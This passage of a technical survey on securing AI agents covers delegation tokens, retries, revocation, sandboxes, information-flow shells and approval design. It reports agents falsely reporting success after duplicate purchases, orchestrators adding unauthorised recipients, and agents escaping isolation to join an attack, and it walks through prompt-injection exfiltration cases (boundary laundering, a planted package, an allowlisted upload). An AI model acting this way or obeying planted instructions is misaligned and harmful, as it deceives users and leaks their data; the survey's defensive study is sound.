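Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, and California's equivalent. In a public statement, Amazon argued that apps that shop for customers should operate openly and respect a business's decision not to take part, as food delivery apps do with restaurants. It also objected that Comet gave customers a worse shopping experience. In its complaint, as quoted by Insurance Journal (2025), Amazon likened Perplexity's conduct to trespass with "code rather than a lockpick".

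In a post quoted by Customer Experience Dive, Perplexity replied that Amazon "does not believe in your right to hire labor" or to have an assistant act for you. It also accused Amazon of wanting shoppers to keep seeing advertisements.

In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney found strong evidence that Perplexity had accessed customers' Amazon accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's. The resulting preliminary injunction barred Perplexity from using AI agents to access Amazon's systems and ordered it to destroy the data those agents had obtained, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). The appeals court suspended the injunction while it heard the case.

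On 4 August the Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction. The decision in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (Smith, 2026) depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers. Amazon argued that Perplexity does, because its servers direct an agent that acts autonomously. Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser filling in an address at checkout, and stressed that its own servers never connect to Amazon's. The three-judge panel held that the user accesses Amazon, with the Assistant as a tool. It found that receiving screenshots and sending instructions did not, by themselves, count as access by Perplexity. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary users criminally liable if they helped the agent gain access.

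The panel didn't need to decide whether a customer's permission outweighs Amazon's refusal, because it found that Perplexity probably hadn't accessed Amazon's computers at all. Smith limits the holding to the record in this case, leaves open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, and notes that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service.

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, but on 10 September the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Amazon had also just blocked Muse, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. People who sent Muse to Amazon's store saw a notice saying that an unauthorised agent violated conditions "to which our customers have agreed".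 Constantin observes that both moves rely on contract law rather than hacking law.

Contract law suits the question better, because users can only delegate authority they have. If a customer's agreement with Amazon validly excludes agents, the customer can't change that by consenting to Comet's prompts. Amazon's strongest argument is that it can't apply suitable limits to an agent it can't recognise. Perplexity's strongest arguments are that a shop doesn't normally choose its customers' browsers or assistants, and that Amazon may be protecting its own competing AI products. A delegation token would let Amazon identify both the customer and the agent, which would answer Amazon's argument. But it would also make the agent easy to block, so a company in Perplexity's position has little reason to offer one unless Amazon agrees to accept it.

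## Shared limits, retries and revocation among several agents

Suppose a shop accepts delegation tokens, and a user lets an agent buy one pair of headphones. The agent delegates the search to two purchasing agents and gives each a token to buy one pair. Both find a good price and buy a pair. Both tokens were valid and neither agent exceeded its own limit, but together they bought two pairs when the user had authorized only one.

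Zhou and Zhang use a one-item purchase like this to show that a credential can still be valid when the action is no longer authorised. Another agent may have used up the limit, an earlier attempt may already have succeeded, or the user may have withdrawn the grant. None of these events changes the credential, which records only what someone permitted when it was issued.

### Reserving part of a shared limit

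The two agents need a shared record of how much of the limit is left. Even then, both might read "one left" before either has bought anything, and both would go ahead. Software therefore has to check the remaining quantity and claim part of it in one indivisible step, called an *atomic reservation*. A request to buy q items succeeds only if

u + r + q ≤ L

The software approves a request to buy q items only if u + r + q ≤ L, where L is the user's limit, u is the number of items already bought, and r is the number reserved for purchases in progress. When it approves a request, it adds q to r in the same step. If L = 1 and nothing has been bought or reserved, Agent A's request for one item passes because 0 + 0 + 1 ≤ 1. Agent B's request for one item then fails because 0 + 1 + 1 > 1. If A's purchase goes through, the software moves the item from r to u. If the shop confirms that the purchase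 failed, the software releases the reservation and B can try again.

Distributed systems have used such reservations for decades. They work only if every agent has to go through the same record, which is hard to arrange when the agents belong to different companies.

### Retrying after a timeout

Suppose Agent A sends its order and gets no reply. The order may have failed, the shop may still be processing it, or the shop may have completed it and the reply was lost. The usual remedy is an *idempotency key*, an identifier that the client attaches to the order and reuses on every retry. A shop that supports these keys carries out at most one order per key.

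Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, compare an agent's options when a check shows no sign of the original order. In the purchase example, the user would end up with this many items:

| Agent's response | Original failed | Original still in progress | Original completed but not yet visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry with the same key | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Retry with a different key | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Don't retry | 0 | 1 | 1 |

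They consider a retry justified in two situations. Either the agent repeats the same order with the same key while the shop still has that key on record, or it has proof, not just an empty order list, that the original attempt ended without effect and can't take effect later.

Li (2026) proves in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* that checking before retrying can't guarantee a single purchase. An agent that always completes the task must eventually order again if the original order never arrived. If the original is only late, the agent can see the same evidence until it reorders, so it still orders again and the user gets two purchases. Waiting solves the problem only if there is a known limit on how long an order can remain in progress.

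Li also ran 25,930 simulated episodes with nine recent models. When a request had succeeded but the reply was lost, leading models told to act exactly once duplicated it in only 0.5% of episodes, because they checked first. When the original request was still in progress, they duplicated it in 56%. When the network delivered the request twice, the duplication rate was 74%.

Stronger models may do somewhat better. Liu, Liu and Lu cite Li's study, in which the duplicate rate for late requests was 65% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 25% for GPT-6 Astra. But changing the tools helped all the models. When every tool that changed something accepted a key, agents attached one in 98% of episodes, and the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. Users can't rely on the agent to tell them about a duplicate, since agents reported success in 90% of the episodes where they had caused one.

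### When the retry no longer looks like the first attempt

A conventional program retries by sending the same request again. An agent may react to a timeout by making a new plan, such as choosing another colour, splitting the order or trying a different shop. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes one way to calculate a key, which shows why this matters:

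k = hash(agent, action type, payload, time bucket)

The payload is the content of the order, and the time bucket is the period in which the agent sends it. If the agent changes the colour, hands the order to another agent or tries again much later, the key changes and the shop treats the retry as a new order. If the agent switches shops, even an unchanged key won't prevent a duplicate order, because the second shop has no record of it.

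Models can also pick the wrong key. In one RetryBench test, the prompt stated the rules and the valid key but also listed an invalid one. When the prompt called the invalid key a "Candidate recovery key", GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in only 10 of 40 decisions and retried with the invalid one in 11. When the prompt called it an "Alternative key string", Luna used the valid key in 39 of 40. GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra always chose correctly. The test covered four simple tasks, so it doesn't show how often such mistakes happen in practice, but the result is a good reason to have the harness manage the keys.

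The harness still can't easily detect that an order for blue headphones from one shop replaces an order for black ones from another. A shared limit handles this case better than a key. If Agent A's unresolved order keeps its reservation and the software counts both orders as purchases under the same grant, the new order fails the check regardless of its wording or the shop.

The drawback is that the user may have no headphones while the first order remains unresolved. Zhou and Zhang point out that releasing the reservation could allow an extra purchase, while holding it indefinitely could block useful work. A refund would fix an extra headphone purchase, but nothing can undo the disclosure if the agent sends a confidential report twice, to two different people.

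### Tokens that can only narrow authority

When authority passes down a chain of agents, each agent should receive no more than the one before it had. In ordinary OAuth, only the authorization server can narrow a token. *Macaroons*, a token design from 2014, let the holder do it by appending a restriction and calculating a new signature from the old one:

σₙ₊₁ = HMAC(σₙ, restriction)

HMAC is a keyed hash that nobody can practically reverse. The next agent receives only the new signature, so it can add restrictions but can't remove any. However, *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) notes that a service needs the original secret to check a macaroon, so any service that can check one could also forge one.

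Prakash's Agent Identity Protocol (AIP) uses public-key signatures to avoid this problem. Each agent that delegates adds a signed block to the token, as in this example:

| Signed by | Recipient | Tools | Spending ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| The organisation | Orchestrator | All | $5.00 |
| Orchestrator | Research agent | Search and browse | $0.50 |
| Research agent | Temporary agent | Search | $0.10 |

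The service that receives the token checks the whole chain and rejects it if any block allows more tools, a larger budget or a later expiry time than an earlier block. The token also limits the number of delegations and requires a stated purpose for each.

AIP rejected all 600 attacks in Prakash's tests, which ran six kinds of attack 100 times each. An ordinary signed token stopped four of the six kinds. The checks are deterministic, so the repetitions add little, and the result mainly shows that the code enforces its rules. AIP accounted for only about 2 milliseconds of a delegation that took 2.7 seconds.

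The guarantee assumes that every service performs the checks properly, and it doesn't cover misuse of permissions that an agent legitimately holds. It also doesn't solve the headphones problem, because AIP's budgets set a ceiling for each token but don't keep a running balance. An orchestrator with a $5 ceiling could give two agents $5 each, and together they could spend $10. Prakash leaves limiting total spending to the software that runs the agents, which would need something like the reservation above.

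### SAGA's control over contact between agents

An agent may also receive requests from agents that belong to strangers. Syros, Suri and colleagues (2025), in *SAGA*, describe a system in which each user writes a contact policy for their agent. A central service called the Provider keeps a register of users and agents and enforces the policies. If Bob's agent wants to contact Alice's, the process is as follows:

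1. Bob's agent asks the Provider for permission. If Alice's policy allows the contact, the Provider supplies a one-time key that Alice created in advance.
2. Bob's agent presents the key to Alice's agent, and the two derive a shared secret.
3. Alice's agent issues a token that only Bob's agent can use, with an expiry time and a maximum number of requests.
4. The agents communicate directly until the token runs out. Bob's agent then needs another one-time key.

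The policy also limits the number of keys for each contact. If Alice allows 15 keys and each token covers 10 requests, Bob's agent can make at most 150 requests unless she allows more keys. She can block it sooner by changing the policy so that the Provider stops issuing new keys.

Syros and colleagues tested SAGA against eight kinds of attack. It rejected seven, including the use of a token stolen from another agent. In the eighth, a malicious agent held a valid token and could misuse it until the token expired or reached its quota. Shorter-lived tokens would reduce this exposure but require more frequent contact with the Provider. With 10 requests per token, SAGA added less than 0.6% to the running time of the fastest task.

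SAGA assumes that the Provider is honest and that a human stands behind each registered user. *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) shows that a compromised Provider could allow forbidden contacts or ignore a user's request to deactivate an agent. The paper's strongest fix requires several copies of the Provider to agree on every decision, and it handles only about 1% as many requests as SAGA. Monitoring keeps about 95% of SAGA's capacity and auditing about 85%, but both detect misconduct without preventing all of it.

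### When an orchestrator's choice looks like the user's order

Permission for two agents to communicate doesn't make every request between them legitimate. Suppose the orchestrating agent in the report task decides on its own to include Bob, and tells a mail agent to send the report to Alice and Bob. The instruction arrives where the mail agent would normally receive the user's order, so the unauthorised choice looks authorised. This is why Anthropic's auto mode also checks tasks when one agent hands them to another.

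Prompt injection can exploit the same gap even if every agent has its own defence. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) argues that individually safe agents can form an unsafe system. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with three agents that each run CaMeL, a defence that keeps untrusted data away from the model that plans.

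Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrate an attack they call "boundary laundering". A user asks for job applicants' details to be summarized and sent to Julie on Slack. A database agent fetches the records, which contain a planted instruction to email the details to an outsider. Neither the database agent's planner nor the orchestrator's sees this text, so their plans don't change. But the orchestrator then inserts the summary, including the planted instruction, into its request to a notification agent. That agent's planner treats the entire request as the user's order and adds a step that emails the outsider.

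The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each request between agents into two channels. The message contains only trusted instructions, such as "Send the provided content to the recipient." A separate set of variables holds the summary and anything else that came from a tool. The receiving planner can use a variable's name in its plan but cannot read the contents. The interpreter blocks a request if its message depends on a tool's output.

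Multi-CaMeL guarantees that untrusted data can't add a step to any agent's plan, although the data can still affect which planned branch an agent follows. The proof covers systems arranged as a tree, in which each agent takes requests from only one other. It also assumes that the interpreter tracks every influence on a message, but multi-CaMeL inherits the gaps that Garby and colleagues found in CaMeL's tracking.

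Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted AgentDojo for several agents and ran 949 attacked cases with each of five models:

| Model | Attack success without CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

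All the attacks that got past CaMeL in individual agents used boundary laundering. The newer models resisted nearly all attacks without added defenses, so the benchmark provides little evidence of what multi-CaMeL would add for them. On a separate set of industrial tasks, putting CaMeL in each agent lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and separating the channels lowered it by another 3.2. For Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. Most of the loss therefore comes from CaMeL, and a designer who already accepts that loss has little reason not to separate the channels.

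Separate channels don't help if the orchestrator's own planner includes Bob. No tool output influenced that choice, so the message counts as trusted. To catch this, the system must compare the request with what the user permitted.

### Withdrawing one delegation

Suppose a planning agent and a billing agent both delegate work to the same review agent, and the user withdraws the planning agent's delegation. Revoking everything downstream of the planning agent would stop the review agent from doing legitimate work for the billing agent. Revoking only within one organisation would be too narrow, because it would leave a partner company's agent active after it had lost its only source of authority.

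Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, treat the delegations as a graph G, with agents as points and each delegation as an arrow, or edge. If the user withdraws edge e, the agents that should lose their authority are

T(e, G) = reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e})

Here reach(G) is the set of agents connected to a trusted starting point by a chain of valid delegations, and the backslash means "without". VERA therefore revokes exactly the agents whose chains of authority all used e. The reviewer stays active because it still has a chain through billing.

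If the user withdraws both delegations to the reviewer at once, the software has to remove both edges before recalculating, because neither withdrawal alone would revoke the reviewer. In tests on random graphs, calculating each withdrawal separately and combining the results missed at least one agent in about 21% of cases.

VERA signs each delegation and revocation, so another organisation can check the result without contacting a central server. Liu, Yu and Jiang replayed 500 LangGraph workflow runs, and all 500 proofs passed the check. They also tested 320 cases in which a shared agent lost one source of authority but still had another. VERA kept the agent active in every case, whereas the alternative of revoking everything downstream always stopped it. VERA's formula guarantees this difference, so the test mainly confirms that the implementation follows the formula.

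The formula requires only one surviving chain, so it doesn't suit an agent that needs approval from two people. The reviewer keeps its authority through billing, but that doesn't mean it should finish the planner's job. Liu, Yu and Jiang acknowledge that authority tied to a particular chain needs a different rule.

VERA also leaves the delivery of revocations to other software. Until the news arrives, an agent can continue to act on old authority, for up to roughly

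v × (TTL + δ)

operations, where v is the rate at which it acts, TTL is the lifetime of the permission it holds, and δ is the delay in delivering the revocation. An agent that makes two calls a minute with a 15-minute token could make 32 more calls if the news took a minute to arrive.

### What revocation can still stop

Even a revocation that arrives immediately can't undo what has already happened. In the report task, its effect depends on how far the assistant has got:

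| When the user revokes the grant | What revocation can stop | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Before the assistant reads the records | The read | Nothing from the records |
| After it has stored their contents | Further reads | The assistant's copies and drafts |
| After it has sent the email request | A retry | The original request, which only the mail service can cancel |
| After Alice has received the report | Further messages | Alice's copy |

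The third case is the hardest if the request has timed out. Zhou and Zhang note that revoking the grant blocks a retry but doesn't show whether the service carried out the original request. The workflow should therefore record the request, the version of the grant that authorised it and that the outcome is unknown. If the request used part of a shared limit, that part should stay reserved.

Normally, the agent could repeat the request with the same idempotency key to learn the result without risking a duplicate. After a revocation, that would be unsafe, because if the original email never reached the mail service, the repeat would send a report the user no longer wants sent. The agent needs a way to check the original request's status without triggering it, and not every service offers one.

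## Confining shells, browsers and other execution environments

Monitors, tokens and revocation can stop an action only if it passes through a point they control. An agent with a shell, the program that runs typed commands, can often bypass those points. In the report task, a monitor might allow the email tool to send only to Alice, but the assistant could still run a script that sends the report to Bob without using that tool.

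A monitor could inspect shell commands too, but the text of a command often doesn't reveal what it will do. *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `curl URL | bash`, which downloads a script from a web address and runs it, so its effects depend on what the server returns. The paper also describes an agent that has to find published work on a topic and compare it with the user's confidential project. One of the papers it downloads contains a planted instruction to install a package called acme-compare. The agent installs the package and runs `acme-compare doc/design.md`. The command looks like part of the task, but the package sends the design document to an attacker. A monitor would have to analyse the package's code and everything that code loads to predict this.

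Confinement makes the prediction unnecessary. It limits what a command can reach or change, whatever the command turns out to do.

### Limits on files, processes and the network

The sandbox in Claude Code, as Anthropic documented it in May 2026, is typical. By default, a shell command can write only to the project folder, but it can read the whole computer except for certain blocked folders. Network traffic goes through a proxy outside the sandbox, which connects only to approved domains. A request for a new domain prompts the user for approval. The operating system applies the same limits to every program that a command starts, so a script can't escape them by launching another script.

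File limits and network limits depend on each other. Without network limits, a hijacked agent could send out any login key it can read. Without file limits, it could change system files to give itself network access.

The sandbox doesn't cover Claude Code's file-editing tools or its control of the user's screen, which have separate permissions. If the sandbox can't start, for example because a required program is missing, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without the sandbox. A company that relies on the sandbox has to change that default.

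Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* compares this sandbox with the boundaries around two other products:

| Product | Boundary | What a hijacked agent could still damage |
|---|---|---|
| Code execution in claude.ai | A temporary container on Anthropic's servers | Files in that session |
| Claude Code | An operating-system sandbox on the user's computer | The project folder |
| Claude Cowork | A virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system) on the user's computer | The folders the user has shared with it |

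Adding the sandbox to Claude Code reduced permission prompts by 84%. Anthropic gave Cowork a stronger boundary than Claude Code because many Cowork users can't judge whether a shell command is safe.

A boundary also has to be outside the agent's control. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues tested OpenClaw and three similar agents in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026). All four enforced file access and processed input at the same privilege level, so an attacker who took over the input processing could also bypass the file checks. Operating systems separate the two to prevent this.

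Safeguards also have to take effect before untrusted code runs. Anthropic received reports of three flaws in Claude Code that let code from a project folder run before the user had said whether to trust that folder. Isolation can also fail in ways its designers didn't foresee, so it needs testing. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents communicated despite measures meant to isolate them from one another, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

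### The trouble with a fixed allowlist

An allowlist approves or rejects each site in advance, but the safety of a request can depend on what the agent sends. Fetching a public web page is normally safe, but if the agent has put confidential text in the URL, the request leaks that text. The allowlist can only permit both requests or block both.

Anthropic's Cowork has to contact Anthropic's servers to work. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could contain hidden instructions and an attacker's access key. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and used the key to upload them to the attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy let the upload through because Anthropic's servers were on its list of allowed destinations. Anthropic said the sandbox had "worked perfectly" even though the data was exfiltrated.

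Anthropic now treats each entry on an allowlist as permission to use every function at that address. It fixed the leak with a second proxy that accepts only requests carrying the session's own token. This works because Anthropic knows which account a Cowork session should use. A company that approves GitHub for its programmers can't tell a legitimate upload from a leak as easily.

### How FLOWSH follows a command

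FLOWSH, a shell described in November 2026, bases each decision on what the command has read so far. Several of its designers also worked on Fides, and it uses the same labels, which record whether data is trusted and who may read it. A command goes through these steps:

1. The agent passes FLOWSH the command and the label on its own context. FLOWSH runs the command in a Linux sandbox that can reach the outside world only through monitored files and a network proxy.
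2. A monitor in the operating system's kernel records every file that the command, or any program it starts, opens for reading. FLOWSH adds each file's label to a running label for the shell.
3. When the command contacts a server, the proxy identifies the address, and FLOWSH adds that address's label before any data comes back. The proxy forwards the request only if the policy allows data with the current running label to go there. Otherwise the request stays unsent, and the command gets an error and continues.
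4. File changes go into a temporary layer on top of the real files. The command can use the changed files, but no other program on the computer can.
5. When the command finishes, FLOWSH checks the changes against the final running label. If all of them are allowed, it applies them. If any are not, it asks the user to approve or reject the whole set, since applying only some changes could leave the files inconsistent.
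6. FLOWSH returns the output with its label, and lists any blocked requests. The agent can run the command again and ask the user to approve a particular request first.

The running label for a command c is the join of the labels on everything that could have influenced it:

ℓ_sh(c) = ℓ_ctx ⊔ ⨆ ℓ(f) ⊔ ⨆ ℓ(e)

Here ℓ_ctx is the label on the agent's context, including any labelled variables in the command, f ranges over the files the command opened, and e over the servers it contacted. FLOWSH stores the label with each file the command changes, so a file that contains untrusted text is still labelled untrusted if another session opens it a week later.

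FLOWSH treats files and network requests differently because it can discard a file change but can't recall data that a server has received. Even a request that only fetches a page counts as sending data.

In Kim and colleagues' tests, the policy protected files that can run code later, such as start-up scripts, from any command with an untrusted label. A command could send data to a server if the command had a trusted label or the server was a permitted reader. In the acme-compare example, FLOWSH would ask the user about installing the package, because the agent has read an untrusted paper and the installation would change protected files. Even if the user agreed, FLOWSH would block the package from sending out the design document.

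### Testing FLOWSH against a worst-case attacker

Kim and colleagues used GPT-6.2 Sol and ran every task three times. They wrote 17 office and programming tasks, such as planning a week from chat messages and a calendar, and added the 89 command-line tasks in the Terminal-Bench benchmark. They also wrote 19 attack cases by planting hostile text in emails, web pages and other material the tasks required. The attacks were designed either to overwrite a file that would later run code or to send confidential data to the attacker's server.

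In this test, the attacker took complete control of the model's output as soon as the hostile text reached the model. The model's trained resistance therefore couldn't affect the result, which makes this a much harsher test than the attack success rates in most model evaluations. With no defence, every attack that reached the model should succeed, and all 51 did.

The evaluation compared FLOWSH with three sandboxes and a system that tracked labels in the agent. The lax sandbox had no restrictions, the standard one followed Claude Code's published settings, and the strict one blocked all file changes and allowed network access only to package repositories. The label-tracking system treated all shell output as untrusted and confidential.

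In the first setting, each system had to request approval for any call it couldn't guarantee was safe. A simulated approver rejected calls the attack had influenced and accepted the rest.

| Defence | Office and programming tasks completed | Approvals per completed task | Terminal-Bench tasks completed | Approvals per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lax sandbox | 96.1% | 6.7 | 77.5% | 9.7 |
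| Standard sandbox | 76.5% | 5.7 | 64.4% | 10.0 |
| Strict sandbox | 47.1% | 0 | 1.9% | 0 |
| Labels in the agent only | 60.8% | 1.8 | 67.8% | 9.4 |
| FLOWSH | 88.2% | 1.2 | 67.8% | 0.4 |

The lax sandbox needed so many approvals because it requested one before every shell command. Many people already let an agent run sandboxed commands without asking, so FLOWSH would save them fewer prompts, but it would close the leaks that their current settings leave open. In 39 of the 45 attacked runs where the hostile text reached the model, FLOWSH's first request for approval was about the attack. People who face few prompts may read them more carefully, but the test can't show whether they do because its simulated approver never made a mistake.

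FLOWSH completed 26 fewer Terminal-Bench runs than the lax sandbox. It ends every program when the command that started it finishes, and 21 of its failures came from tasks that need a program to keep running in the background. Most of the loss therefore had little to do with labels, and better engineering might recover many of those tasks.

In the second setting, nobody was available to approve anything. FLOWSH and the label-tracking agent blocked whatever they couldn't guarantee, and the sandboxes allowed whatever their fixed rules permitted.

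| Defence | Attack success rate | Office and programming tasks completed | Terminal-Bench tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lax sandbox | 100% | 94.1% | 77.9% |
| Standard sandbox | 7.7% | 76.5% | 64.8% |
| Strict sandbox | 0% | 47.1% | 2.2% |
| Labels in the agent only | 0% | 35.3% | 21.3% |
| FLOWSH | 0% | 58.8% | 61.8% |

The standard sandbox looks like a good compromise here, but it faced no attack like the one on Cowork, which sent data to an approved address. The attacks that tried to steal data all sent it to the attacker's own server, which was not on the allowlist.

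All of FLOWSH's failures behind its 58.8% completion rate came from tasks that involved both untrusted and confidential data. It completed 6 of those 27 runs (22.2%), compared with all 24 runs in which the data was either entirely trusted or entirely public. With the simulated approver, it completed 21 of the 27. The lax sandbox completed at least 24 of them without approvals, so the model was capable of the work. In 18 of the 21 failures, FLOWSH had blocked a network request or another tool call that would otherwise have gone to the approver.

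The 22.2% therefore measures how often ordinary work requires an action that labels can't distinguish from a leak. An agent that has read a stranger's email and the user's private calendar may have a good reason to contact an outside server. The label indicates that the email could have influenced the request, but not whether it did. Nine of the 17 tasks were of this kind, and so is the report task once the assistant opens an outside document. The sample is small, but it suggests that FLOWSH can safely run a lot of programming work unattended, while much office work will still need a person or a more precise way to track influence.

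### What FLOWSH leaves open

The labels in the tests were probably better than most users would have, because Kim and colleagues set them by hand to suit each task. For a draft paper, for instance, they listed a research team as the permitted readers. FLOWSH also gives each network address a single label, so it treats all of GitHub as equally trusted and can't distinguish between two accounts at the same address. If a user made Anthropic's servers permitted readers of a folder, FLOWSH would not stop the upload that defeated Cowork's first proxy. Kim and colleagues suggest that a later version could account for the credentials a request uses.

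The policy in the tests also let a command send confidential data anywhere if everything that had influenced the command was trusted. This assumes that the user's instructions are safe. In an internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher emailed an employee a ready-made prompt with a step that sent login credentials to an outside server. The employee pasted it into Claude Code, and Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 runs. Someone could use the same trick to get a trusted project file past FLOWSH's policy. Removing the exception for trusted data would prevent this but require more approvals. A fixed limit on files and addresses would also help, and FLOWSH can enforce one alongside its labels.

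Each shell call took between 0.4 and 1 second with FLOWSH, compared with less than 0.1 seconds in the lax sandbox. Whole tasks took 17–34% longer, which seems a modest slowdown in exchange for an agent that can work unattended.

### Confining a browser agent

A browser agent's clicks, keystrokes and scrolls are even harder to check than shell commands. A click at the same point on the screen may open an email or delete it, depending on what is displayed there. Blocking one route to a website isn't enough either. In *ceLLMate*, Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) stopped an agent from going directly to a website, but it found the site through a search engine and clicked the result.

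ceLLMate, a browser extension, checks the requests that the browser sends to a website's server. Unlike clicks, these have a fixed meaning. On the code-hosting site GitLab, for example, a particular request always adds a new login key to the user's account. The website's developers publish an "agent sitemap", which lists such requests and what each one does. They or another trusted party also write a set of policies, such as "allow a purchase up to a maximum amount". A language model that sees only the user's request and the available policies picks the ones the task needs. The user confirms the choice, and the extension blocks everything else.

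Enforcing a spending limit takes a detailed policy. On Amazon, the request that places an order doesn't contain the total, so ceLLMate has to read it from the checkout page first. An agent could also exceed a $50 limit by placing two $49 orders, so the policy needs a counter.

Recent models picked exactly the right policies in at least 94% of shopping, travel and programming tasks. In one error, a model confused a wish list with a shopping cart and granted permission to add a sofa to the cart. To test enforcement, Meng and colleagues wrote scripts for 12 attacks on GitLab, such as deleting a project, and ran them as if an attacker fully controlled the agent. ceLLMate blocked all 12. Every attack needed an action that the task's policy didn't allow, so the test confirms that the extension enforces its policies but doesn't evaluate the policies themselves. The extension added 7–15% to page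 load times.

ceLLMate doesn't track data. If the task allows the agent to comment on GitLab, a hijacked agent can put a secret in the comment. It also depends on websites to write sitemaps and keep them up to date. A bank might do this to protect its customers, but a shop that wants to keep agents out has little reason to.

### Confining tool servers

Many MCP servers run on the user's own computer and can do anything the user can. Even Cowork runs them outside its virtual machine, partly because some need to work with other programs on the computer. When the agent calls a malicious server, the server's own code can read files and send them out, so the attacker doesn't have to deceive the model.

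*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) adapts Android's permission system to this problem. Each server comes with a manifest that lists the general kinds of access it needs, such as reading files or using the network. When the server starts, the user narrows these to particular folders and addresses. AgentBound then runs the server in a container that blocks everything else. In one test, a server that supposedly looked up places on Google Maps secretly switched to an attacker's address. The connection failed because the container allowed only Google's address.

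The manifests are the weak point, because somebody has to write them. Bühler and colleagues had language models generate manifests for 296 popular servers and sent 96 of them to the servers' developers. Most developers never replied, so the reported 80.9% accuracy is based on only 17 acceptances and 4 rejections. Two of the researchers also wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers, which allowed a more informative comparison. The generated manifest was identical for 28 of them, and most of the errors were missing permissions, which would stop a server from working properly but not endanger the user.

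According to the generated manifests, 83% of the servers need outgoing network access and 74% need to read files. More than half must therefore need both, which is enough to leak a file. Much of the protection depends on how tightly the user limits the folders a server can read and the addresses it can contact.

AgentBound stopped all nine test attacks that tried to go beyond a server's permitted files, programs or addresses. It didn't stop an attack in which a clock server's description told the agent to redirect cryptocurrency payments made through a different server, because the clock server itself did nothing forbidden. AgentBound added less than a millisecond to each operation and a few tenths of a second to server startup.

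Zhou and Zhang note that ceLLMate and AgentBound both cover routes that a check on tool calls may miss, but that their precision depends on how well a restriction translates into the requests or objects they control. For example, "Send the report only to Alice" translates badly into a list of network addresses, because a mail server at one address can deliver to both Alice and Bob.

### What trusted hardware protects

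Sandboxes protect a computer from the agent running on it. An agent in a data centre may also need protection from the computer, because whoever controls the machine can normally read everything in its memory. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) surveys hardware that prevents this. In a *trusted execution environment*, the hardware isolates part of the processor's memory and computation from the operating system and the cloud company's software. Some versions protect a single program, others a whole virtual machine, and some of NVIDIA's chips extend the protection to the graphics processors that run the model.

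The hardware can also produce an *attestation*, a signed statement of which software is running inside. In the report task, the user's company could check this statement before releasing the confidential records or a mail token to the assistant. A dishonest administrator at the cloud company could then neither read the records nor secretly replace the assistant's software with a modified copy.

The protection applies only inside that environment, which usually excludes external tools, storage and web services. A second agent may run in a separate environment that needs its own attestation. Forough and colleagues found no established system that covers an agent's whole chain of work.

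The hardware also doesn't protect the agent from what it reads. If a planted line led the assistant to send the report to Bob, attestation would still correctly show that the approved software was running.

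## Human and automated approval before an action

Labels, monitors and sandboxes leave some actions undecided, such as the email to Alice after the assistant has read an outsider's document. A person or another model then has to decide whether to allow each one. Systems such as FLOWSH make these decisions rarer, but some remain.

An approval protects the user only if the agent takes the action the approver agreed to and the approver was right to agree. Software can largely guarantee the first condition, but good judgment is much harder to get, whether the approver is a person or a model.

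### What an approval has to specify

Suppose the assistant displays "Send the report to Alice?" and the user clicks "yes". If the system records only the click, a lot can change before the message is sent.

| Detail | What can happen if the approval leaves it out |
|---|---|
| Operation | The assistant uses approval for a draft to send a message |
| Recipient | The assistant adds Bob as a blind copy |
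| Content | The assistant edits the report after the user has read it |
| Amount | A payment of $50 becomes $500 |
| Time | The message waits in a queue until after Alice has changed jobs |
| Number of uses | One approval covers ten messages |

Payment regulators dealt with this problem before agents existed. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) cites European rules that require the code authorising a remote payment to be linked to the amount and the payee. The payer must see both, and changing either invalidates the code. For agents, the paper proposes that an approval should count only if someone who has taken over the agent can't produce it, and only if it is bound to the exact action that runs.

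Many approvals fail this test. If an agent asks for a "yes" in a chat, anyone who can write in that chat can supply it. A one-time code from the user's phone is harder to obtain, but it doesn't identify the action being approved. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten software frameworks for running agents and could measure how eight of them tied approvals to actions. In four of those, the action could change after the approval.

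A web page can change a request after the user approves it. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) describes a page that shows a harmless recipient while the user reads, then rewrites a hidden field after the user clicks to approve. The defence records the approved recipient and amount and compares them with the request as it leaves the browser. If either differs, it stops the request and asks the user for approval again.

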